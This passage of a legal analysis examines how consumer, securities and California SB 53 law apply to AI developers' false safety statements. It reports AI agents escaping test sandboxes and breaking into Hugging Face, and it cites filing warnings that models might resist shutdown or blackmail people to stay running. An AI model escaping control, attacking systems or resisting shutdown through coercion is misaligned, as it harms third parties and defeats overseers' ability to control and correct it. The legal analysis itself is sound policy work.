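OpenAI can argue that California's case involves no consumer transaction, because nobody bought the experimental models and mismanaging research does not ordinarily deceive a company's customers. This defence defeated New York City's suit against the oil companies, but it should be weaker in California, where the UCL covers business practices in general. It might be stronger in states whose statutes cover only advertising or sales to consumers.

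Materiality is a more serious problem for Bonta. California's courts have described a statement as material if a reasonable person would find it important in choosing what to do "in the transaction in question". A business that lets OpenAI's agents into its computers cares whether OpenAI can control them. But Bonta also says OpenAI misled the wider public, and a transaction is harder to name there. An ordinary resident who had known the truth about the sandboxes would probably have done nothing differently.

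Some people who were not customers might have acted, though, had they known that OpenAI's agents were escaping. A website operator, for example, could have tightened its security or blocked traffic from the company. That decision would have nothing to do with buying ChatGPT, but a false assurance could still have affected it. If a court accepted that kind of decision as enough, the materiality test would cover at least some bystanders, but not where the danger is one that nobody outside the company can guard against.

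The California ruling in Kasky v. Nike favours the state on free speech. A company's statement about its testing would probably count as commercial speech in marketing aimed at businesses, but the same words might not in a research paper or evidence to a legislature. Justice Breyer's worry about ideological private plaintiffs does not apply, because a public prosecutor is suing. California's statute for quickly dismissing suits that attack protected speech also exempts the attorney general's enforcement actions.

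OpenAI has also raised free speech in private litigation. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Her case concerns help that ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman, so a ruling on it might matter more to Florida's suit than to California's, since leaving agents without supervision is not speech.

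The companies may also argue that federal policy rules out these suits. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to work with Congress towards a single national standard for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An executive order alone cannot override a state's consumer law, but an act of Congress could. Such an act might override only state laws written for AI and leave in place older laws that forbid all businesses from deceiving people.

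The most difficult question of fact may be whether OpenAI's statements were false when it made them. A sandbox can fail even if OpenAI honestly described how it worked. Honesty is not a complete defence under the UCL, but Bonta still has to show that the statements were misleading. "We monitor every test" is false if OpenAI left some tests unmonitored, but "We have appropriate safeguards" is a judgment, and one escape does not prove it wrong. An assurance that OpenAI published after it had seen several escapes would be much harder to defend, so a large part of the case could depend on the dates of the 80 incidents.

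## Securities regulators: false safety statements in the sale of shares

To win a deception claim, California may have to explain what an ordinary resident would have done differently had OpenAI told the truth about its tests. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the federal securities laws, can avoid that question because it protects people deciding whether to invest. But it can act only on false statements connected with an investment.

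### What the SEC has to prove

The SEC relies mainly on Rule 10b-5, which covers purchases and sales of securities, and section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers offers and sales. Under both, the SEC must ordinarily prove that a company made a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor. It does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. The purchaser-seller rule, which stops people who never traded from suing, does not apply to the SEC.

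The SEC can sometimes win by proving only negligence. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), salesmen at a brokerage falsely told customers that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, was about to make a small car. Their supervisor, Peter Aaron, learned from Lawn-A-Mat's lawyer that this was untrue but did not stop them. The Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5 and the first part of section 17(a). Negligence is enough under the second part, which forbids obtaining money through a false statement, and the third, which forbids practices that operate as a fraud on buyers.

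This would help the SEC in the invented case, where the engineers who skipped the evaluation may never have seen the pledge. If the developer was selling shares at the time, the SEC could argue that a careful company would have compared its website with its practice.

The developer would reply that it wrote the pledge for the public, not for investors. SolarWinds, a software company, made a similar argument about a statement on its website that described its passwords and access controls to customers. Hackers linked to Russia later used the company's software to break into government agencies. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023, alleging that the company's staff had known the statement was false. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the website statement go ahead, because investors could read it too. The SEC dropped the case in November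 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had lied.

### Theranos and its private investors

Both laws cover shares in private companies. Theranos, which never listed on a stock exchange, raised more than $700 million by claiming that it could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood. According to the SEC, its own machine could do only about a dozen tests, and the company ran most of the others on ordinary commercial equipment. Theranos also falsely told investors that the American military was using the machine in Afghanistan.

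Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, settled with the SEC in 2018 without admitting the allegations. She paid $500,000, returned 18.9 million shares, gave up voting control and accepted a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

In January 2022 a criminal jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of conspiring to defraud patients. Patients had more reason to be angry than investors did, since a wrong test result could lead someone to take the wrong medicine. Patients in Arizona did get refunds, through a $4.65 million settlement that the state's attorney general had reached with Theranos in 2017.

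An AI developer that sells shares privately to venture funds is in the same legal position as Theranos. In the invented case, the SEC could sue over a sale to the private investor without proving that she knew of the pledge.

### Boeing and Vale

In two of the SEC's cases over safety statements, hundreds of people who may never have owned a share had died.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In a press release a month after the first crash, Boeing pointed to possible mistakes by pilots and maintenance crews and called the 737 MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already found that MCAS was a safety problem, and Boeing was redesigning it. After the second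 crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through certification. By then Boeing had found documents suggesting that it had not told the aviation regulator everything about MCAS.

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting the SEC's findings. The SEC charged them with negligence under section 17(a), which applied because Boeing had sold bonds to the public while giving these assurances. The SEC set up a fund for harmed investors, but the victims' families received nothing from it. They received $500 million under a separate January 2021 agreement, in which Boeing settled a criminal charge of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration.

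Before its dam at Brumadinho collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people, the Brazilian mining company Vale told investors in its sustainability reports that it followed the strictest international practices and that auditors had certified all its dams as stable. The SEC alleged that Vale had known for years that this dam did not meet international standards and had obtained the certificates by manipulating the audits. Vale had meanwhile raised more than $1 billion from bond investors.

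In March 2023 Vale settled for $55.9 million, a $25 million penalty plus $30.9 million in disgorgement and interest. It admitted nothing, and the SEC dropped its claims of intentional fraud. This money was not for the victims' families either. In 2021 Vale had agreed to pay about $7 billion for repairs and compensation in a settlement with Brazilian authorities, and that settlement did not depend on what Vale had told investors.

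Vale's statements would have been false even if the dam had held, but the SEC would have had more trouble proving that investors cared about them. The collapse reduced the company's value by more than $4 billion. New York lost to Exxon partly because it had no evidence that the disputed figures mattered to the market. Even without the collapse, the SEC could have pointed to 2015, when another dam, owned by a company that Vale half owned, collapsed and killed 19 people. That gave investors a reason to ask about Vale's other dams. An AI developer's investors may have a similar reason to ask about safety since the attack on Hugging Face.

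Boeing and Vale could comply with the settlements by telling investors the truth, without building a safer aircraft or dam.

The SEC must learn of a false statement before it can act, and it pays for tips. If original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A tip that led to a settlement the size of Boeing's could be worth $20 million to $60 million. The informant does not need to have bought shares or lost anything, so the employee in the invented case could apply even if she earned more at the developer than she would have elsewhere. The bystander could also apply, but he probably has no information that the SEC lacks.

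### Disgorgement when no investor has lost money

Until June 2026, courts disagreed about whether the SEC could take a wrongdoer's profits if no investor had suffered a financial loss.

The disagreement over whether the SEC must show investor loss to obtain disgorgement began with *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Charles Liu and his wife had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a California cancer clinic that they never built. According to Mondaq, the Supreme Court allowed disgorgement, but only of net profits and only if awarded for victims. In *SEC v. Govil* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers New York inferred that an investor who had lost no money was not a victim. Appeals courts in Boston and San Francisco disagreed, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Decides SEC May Obtain Disgorgement Without Showing Investor Loss*.

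Ongkaruck Sripetch was one of 15 defendants in an SEC lawsuit over a series of fraudulent schemes. He accepted a judgment against him but objected to giving up more than $4.1 million, as Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) recounts. He argued that the SEC had not shown that he cost investors any money.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him on 4 June 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on traditional principles of equity, which "do not require a showing of pecuniary loss" before a court takes unjust profits (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). Disgorgement is meant to take away what the wrongdoer gained by violating investors' rights (Proskauer, *Supreme Court Rejects Pecuniary Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*), and the amount does not depend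 on what investors lost.

The ruling could matter a great deal when a technology company's shares are rising. Suppose the developer in the invented case sells 50 million new shares at $100 while its pledge is false, and the price would have been $98 if investors had known the truth. The lie brought in an extra $100 million. If the shares then rise to $150 because the model sells well, and stay there when the breach comes out, the buyers have no loss under *Dura*. Under *Govil*, the developer could have argued that it had nothing to repay. After the ruling, the SEC can ask for the $100 million, although it must still reasonably estimate how much the lie brought in. If the developer sold no shares while the pledge was false, there may be no profit to take.

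The Court did not settle who should get the money. *Liu* left open whether the SEC may collect profits it cannot feasibly return to investors. Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms* notes that the new decision did not resolve the SEC's argument that a later statute had freed it from the limits in *Liu*. If the money goes to the Treasury, the bystander will benefit only as a taxpayer. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether defendants now have a right to a jury in such cases, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without Proving Investor Loss*. A jury right could slow these cases.

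### What a stock-market listing changes

A company that offers shares to the public must first file with the SEC a registration statement that describes its business and risks. If that statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought the registered shares sue the company. They usually do not have to prove reliance, and an honest mistake is no defence for the company.

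| Claim | State of mind | Reliance | Investor's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC under Rule 10b-5 | Knowledge or recklessness | Not required | Not required |
| SEC under the second and third parts of section 17(a) | Negligence | Not required | Not required |
| Investor under Rule 10b-5 | Knowledge or recklessness | Required, but sometimes presumed | Required, and the investor must show that the fraud caused it |
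| Investor against the company under section 11 | None | Usually not required | Required, but the company must prove any other cause |

Section 11 also covers some statements of opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer. Although the belief may be sincere, the statement could mislead investors because they would assume the company had some proper basis for it. A developer that says it believes its model is safe enough to release could mislead investors in the same way if nobody had tested the model.

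Damages under section 11 depend on the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, and they first traded on the exchange at $111.50. If a hypothetical developer's shares had the same prices and fell to $90 when a false safety statement came to light, someone who paid $111.50 would lose $21.50 a share but recover nothing under section 11, because the damages exclude anything she paid above $83. If the shares fell to $70, she could claim at most $13 a share.

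She would also have to trace her shares to the registration statement. When Slack listed its shares in 2019, 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones were available for sale. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares and sued when the price fell, but he could not prove which kind he had. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 11 covers only shares issued under the registration statement that the buyer says is false.

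Tracing is usually easier soon after an ordinary offering, because existing shareholders agree not to sell for several months. At Anthropic, these agreements, called lock-ups, last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the founders and largest holders. But they let holders sell about 3.6 billion shares earlier, and employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic also agreed to sell $26 billion of unregistered shares privately to other technology companies, without lock-ups, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*. Federal resale rules will still usually keep those shares off the exchange for at least six months.

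Someone who received shares in the offering at $83 can probably trace them. Someone who bought on the exchange that morning may be unable to show that her shares did not come from an employee. She could still sue under Rule 10b-5 and use the fraud-on-the-market presumption, but she would need to prove scienter.

In private suits, a federal safe harbour also protects a listed company's forward-looking statements if the company attaches meaningful warnings to them, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker actually knew they were false. "We will not run such a model without approval" could qualify because it describes the company's plans, but "An evaluator approved this model" could not. The safe harbour does not apply to suits by the SEC. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, though judges have developed a similar rule for statements with specific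 warnings.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, 10 November (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)) and 17 November. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. The offering raised about $93.5 billion, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*.

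Anthropic's original filing has 335 pages, of which 93 describe risks, compared with 38 pages of risks in SpaceX's filing (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay running (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said that it often has to make a judgement call about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

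In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that its growing use of AI in research might improve its models' capabilities faster than it could develop and test safety measures, a risk its Responsible Scaling Policy covers. According to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, an Arabic-language report on the amendment, the company told investors that future models might soon reach the policy's threshold for progress that AI has greatly accelerated. It had noticed earlier accelerations only after they happened. It also promised to keep people involved in its research for the foreseeable future, and disclosed that it was considering changes to the policy to keep people in control.

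Investors therefore knew that the policy might change soon, and they could infer the same from its history. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and lists nine versions in less than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* reported that the company also told investors it may delay training or restrict a release when its safety measures are insufficient, wording that leaves it free to do neither.

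*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concludes that Anthropic played down in its filing both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, the company will let outside evaluators in but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

### Whether candour to investors helps the public

Tom's Hardware reports that Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called Anthropic's worst-case scenarios typical of young technology companies going public and said that such language helps with potential liabilities. He is probably right, because an investor who was told that safeguards might fail and that the policy might change will find it hard to argue that she expected otherwise. The warnings also protect the company from the opposite complaint, that it lost sales by holding a model back.

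But a company cannot protect itself by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had kept describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility for more than two years after learning of a real case. If the developer in the invented case had skipped the evaluation and then warned investors that it "may not always" use an outside evaluator, the warning would be misleading.

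If the developer instead disclosed the skipped evaluation in its registration statement but left the pledge on the page where it sells subscriptions, its new investors would have no complaint. Subscribers would still be deceived, since few read a 335-page filing before paying $20 a month, and the FTC or a state could act for them as before. Bystanders could learn of the danger from the filing but would not gain much, because they have no shares to sell and could not avoid the risk by declining to buy any.

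Investors can at least demand a lower price for taking on most risks, but not for the risk of the worst outcomes. As thezvi points out, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically.

On the day trading began, Amodei went further than these warnings, promising in a public statement that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Shareholders might argue that the safe harbour does not cover this promise because he made it in connection with the offering. They would still have trouble showing a breach, because the promise depends on how confident the company is.

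Anthropic also has a legal duty to consider the public, because it is a public benefit corporation. According to the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with those of people materially affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. But a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust if all seven founders agree, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first*.

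The listing made it much easier for shareholders to enforce this duty in court. Delaware law requires plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, once it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2% was worth more than $19 billion. A pension fund can now easily qualify, but it would have a hard case because Delaware courts accept almost any balance the directors strike if their decision is informed and disinterested. People affected by Anthropic's conduct who own no shares cannot sue over the balance.

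## Laws that forbid false statements about catastrophic risk

The FTC and the SEC protect people who buy products or shares, and most state consumer laws do much the same. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies even if nobody bought anything.

### What SB 53 forbids

The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The invented developer in the earlier example received $480 million a year from two million people paying $20 a month. If it also earned a little over $20 million from business customers, as assumed here, it would count as large.

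SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

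No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, and it may not make such a statement about its compliance.

The duty to comply changes more than the bans do. Under the law of deception, a developer that sincerely made a pledge and later broke it may not have deceived anyone. Under SB 53, if the pledge is in the framework, the attorney general needs to show only that the developer ran the model without the evaluator's approval, not that anyone read the pledge or that the developer was insincere.

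SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep a pledge it made somewhere else, such as in a blog post. Anthropic, for example, covers its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could break a promise in that policy without necessarily breaking SB 53. But if it falsely claimed to be following the policy, that would probably be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

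The bans exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the invented case, the website staff may honestly have believed that an evaluator had approved the model, but a judge could still find that the company acted unreasonably by not checking. The exception covers only statements, so honesty would not excuse a developer's failure to comply with its framework.

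SB 53 also makes it harder for a large developer to keep quiet about a skipped evaluation. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If it uses the model only internally, it instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made, usually every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential, so the bystander might never learn that no evaluator had seen the model.

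### Who can enforce it

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without risking a penalty under it. The attorney general could still treat the lie as an unlawful business practice under the UCL. The attorney general could also use the UCL to seek an injunction, a remedy SB 53 does not mention.

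A private plaintiff might also sue under the UCL. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place and reserves to the attorney general only the power to seek its penalty. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under the UCL over violations of a federal law on bank disclosures, although Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly. A subscriber could argue that she may likewise sue under the UCL over a violation of SB 53. The developer would reply that the legislature wanted the attorney general alone to enforce SB 53. Even if the subscriber won that argument, she would have to show that she lost money or property, so this route would not help the bystander.

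The attorney general may need help from a laboratory's staff to discover a violation there. SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They can report a violation to the attorney general and sue an employer that retaliates. The law does not protect contractors in this way, so an outside evaluator's employees would be taking more of a risk if they reported that the developer had stopped sending them models.

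The $1 million cap is low for companies of this size. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. In the invented case, the evaluation would have cost $5 million, so a developer that skipped it and paid one maximum penalty would still save $4 million.

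The total could be much larger if a judge found many violations. Neither SB 53 nor the UCL defines a violation. If each day that a false pledge stayed online were a separate violation, the maximum penalty for a year would be $365 million. But a developer would argue that it made only one statement. The attorney general could also seek UCL penalties for the same conduct.

### "Materially" false to whom

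SB 53 does not require a buyer, reliance or loss, but a statement violates it only if it is *materially* false or misleading. The law does not define "materially" or specify to whom the statement must matter, so a court could read the requirement in several ways.

A court could ask whether the statement would matter to a reasonable customer. California judges know this test from UCL cases, and the legislature put SB 53 in the same code as the UCL. The attorney general would then again have to prove that subscribers care about evaluations. This reading fits poorly with the rest of SB 53, because the law covers risks from models that no customer has used.

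The court could instead ask whether the statement would matter to public officials, as federal courts do with lies told to the government. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), which concerned false statements by a naturalized citizen, the Supreme Court called a statement material if it had a natural tendency to influence the official decision. The California legislature wrote that it wanted to give "the government and the public" accurate information. A false claim that an evaluator had approved a model could easily influence whether officials investigate it. It is less clear that a statement on a subscription page is addressed to officials.

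The legislature's reference to the public supports a third reading, under which a statement is material if a reasonable member of the public would consider it important in judging how dangerous the developer's models are. This reading would include the bystander, even though he could not have done anything with the information. People make decisions other than purchases, such as whether to ask their representatives for stricter laws, and this answers a developer who might object that importance means little without a decision to measure it against.

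Finally, "materially" might describe the size of the falsehood rather than its effect on anyone. SB 53 uses the word this way elsewhere, as when it refers to a "material" change in a framework or a model that "materially" contributes to deaths. On this reading, a developer whose model later proved harmless could argue that it had not materially misstated the risk. The argument would be harder to make about a false claim to have followed its framework, since the evaluator either approved the model or did not.

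The table applies each reading to a claim that the developer obtained the promised approval. The last column concerns a developer that finished its tests three days late, a lapse like one Anthropic disclosed in 2024, but said it had finished on time.

| Test of materiality | No approval, dangerous model | No approval, harmless model | Tests three days late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable customer | Only if customers care about evaluations | Only if customers care about evaluations | Probably not material |
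| Public officials | Material | Probably material | Probably not material |
| Reasonable member of the public | Material | Probably material | Probably not material |
| Size of the falsehood | Material | Doubtful as a claim about risk, material as a claim about compliance | Not material |

The reading based on the public seems closest to the law's purpose, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally. A judge could also combine readings, for instance by ignoring trivial errors and then asking what the public would want to know.

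No reading of the law helps if the developer openly rewrites its framework before it acts. Suppose it deletes the pledge on Monday, publishes the new text with a reason, and runs the model on Tuesday. It has made no false statement and has complied with the framework then in force. SB 53 requires the developer to give a justification for the change but does not require the justification to be a good one.

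A developer has 30 days to publish a material change, which could leave an outdated pledge on its website. It might approve a new framework internally on 1 March, run the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. It would claim to have complied with the new framework throughout. But anyone who read the old pledge during March would have been misled, so the attorney general could still sue over the statement. A company that knew it had changed its policy would struggle to invoke the good-faith exception.

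### How the bill became weaker

State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their models for dangers, build in a way to shut them down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then appointed a group of experts. Wiener's SB 53 followed their advice and relied mainly on disclosure.

Even this narrower bill lost much of its force during 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the July version and the committee's amendments to it. The committee's September analysis, which has the same title, lists what the legislature had since removed "to address opposition concerns".

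| Provision | Summer 2025 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content of the safety document | Procedures "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| False statement made reasonably and in good faith | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
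| Assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summary sent to the state |
| Contractors who report violations | Protected | Not protected |

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still complained that a company could pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error", and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

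A few changes made the bill stronger. The legislature added a separate requirement that developers comply with their safety documents and a ban on false statements about compliance. The July text had only required developers to "implement" the documents. The legislature also lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The legislature also narrowed the incidents that developers must report to the state. The July 2025 version of the bill included a loss of control that damaged property, but the final law requires that it cause death or bodily injury. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack might have met the threshold under the earlier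 wording. A Newsom spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made that request in August.

The bans on false statements apply even without a reportable incident, so they could still cover what OpenAI said about its controls before the attack. The state's November suit accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public", according to the California Attorney General's Office in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), but the suit's main claims rest on older laws.

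### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that at this level the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

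OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with an ability to work on its own for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work. OpenAI had acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

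The state's lawyers would find it easier to attack OpenAI's conduct than its statements. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed its reading of the framework, the good-faith exception protects its statement that it complied. The exception does not apply to the duty to comply, so a judge would have to decide what the framework required. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. They might hesitate to do the same with a framework, because a penalty is at stake and courts tend to read penal laws in the defendant's favour.

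A representative of the attorney general told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute produced no official interpretation of the framework or of SB 53, but it showed that outsiders can spot a possible violation if a framework contains a fairly specific rule and the developer publishes how it classified the model. In the invented case, the developer published nothing about the evaluation, so a group like the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the pledge.

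### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general will enforce it. The legislature's 2025 version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days unless an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, in which case the deadline is shorter.

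Illinois based SB 315, enacted in mid-2026, on the other two laws, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats as signs of an emerging consensus. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. Three attorneys general could also pursue a developer over one false statement, so the total penalties for a broken pledge might exceed California's cap.

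Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that supplies one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whatever the company has told the public. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, 3% would be $1.95 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

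These fines also cover misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information, but not every false statement to the public. The developer in the invented case might have broken its pledge without breaking the AI Act if it supplied its model in Europe and skipped the outside approval but assessed the risks adequately in some other way. A developer that promised nothing could still owe a fine for inadequate testing. A bystander would probably prefer the European approach because it deals with the danger directly.

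### Promises that OpenAI made to two states

OpenAI made a different kind of promise when it restructured in October 2025, this time to the states of California and Delaware. Both states supervise charities, and OpenAI needed their attorneys general not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. In return, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep a safety and security committee that can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

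OpenAI made these commitments to the states. If it abolished the committee, an attorney general could object that it had broken a commitment, without having to prove that anyone was deceived, relied on the committee or lost money. The states can also refuse to release OpenAI from them, whereas a developer can delete a pledge from its website at any time.

A member of the public probably could not enforce these laws. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had taken government money and promised in return to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue over the broken promises, because the contracts were meant to benefit the public as a whole. A bystander has an even weaker claim than those residents, who had been promised jobs.

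The undertakings are mainly about who makes decisions. The committee may halt a release but doesn't have to, so OpenAI could comply fully even if the committee approved a dangerous model. To make the invented pledge enforceable this way, a state would have to negotiate a term requiring an outside evaluator's approval for models above a stated capability level. States rarely have that much bargaining power. California and Delaware had it because OpenAI, unlike most of its rivals, began as a charity.

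### Objections

Developers may promise less if they can be punished for breaking their promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. A cautious lawyer would advise a client to choose a plan that is easy to follow. A large developer can't stay completely silent, because it must publish a plan that addresses ten subjects, including its use of outside evaluators. But it could write that it "consults outside experts where appropriate", which would be hard to violate. The legislature made such vague statements easier when it dropped the requirement of specific detail.

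It is uncertain how much the public would lose if developers wrote vaguer frameworks. A vague framework is less useful than a specific one that the developer follows, but a specific one that it secretly ignores may be worse than either, because it gives people false confidence. Developers also have reasons unrelated to SB 53 to be specific, such as attracting staff and reassuring large customers. Because the penalty is capped at $1 million, fear of it alone seems unlikely to determine what they write.

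SB 53 may also violate the First Amendment, and the features that make it useful to bystanders are the most open to challenge. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the federal law used to convict a local water board member who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The Court rejected the idea that the Constitution never protects a lie. Several justices distinguished laws against fraud and perjury, which are tied to a particular harm or setting. A developer could argue that SB 53 punishes lies without requiring that they harm anybody.

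In reply, California could rely on the ruling against Nike if the statement appears in marketing. A framework that the law requires also resembles a report to the government, and the justices in *Alvarez* did not question laws against lying to officials. SB 53 imposes civil rather than criminal penalties and excuses reasonable mistakes. A judge might also avoid the constitutional problem by reading "materially" narrowly, perhaps by requiring that a statement be able to influence an official or a customer. That reading would save the law but give bystanders less protection.

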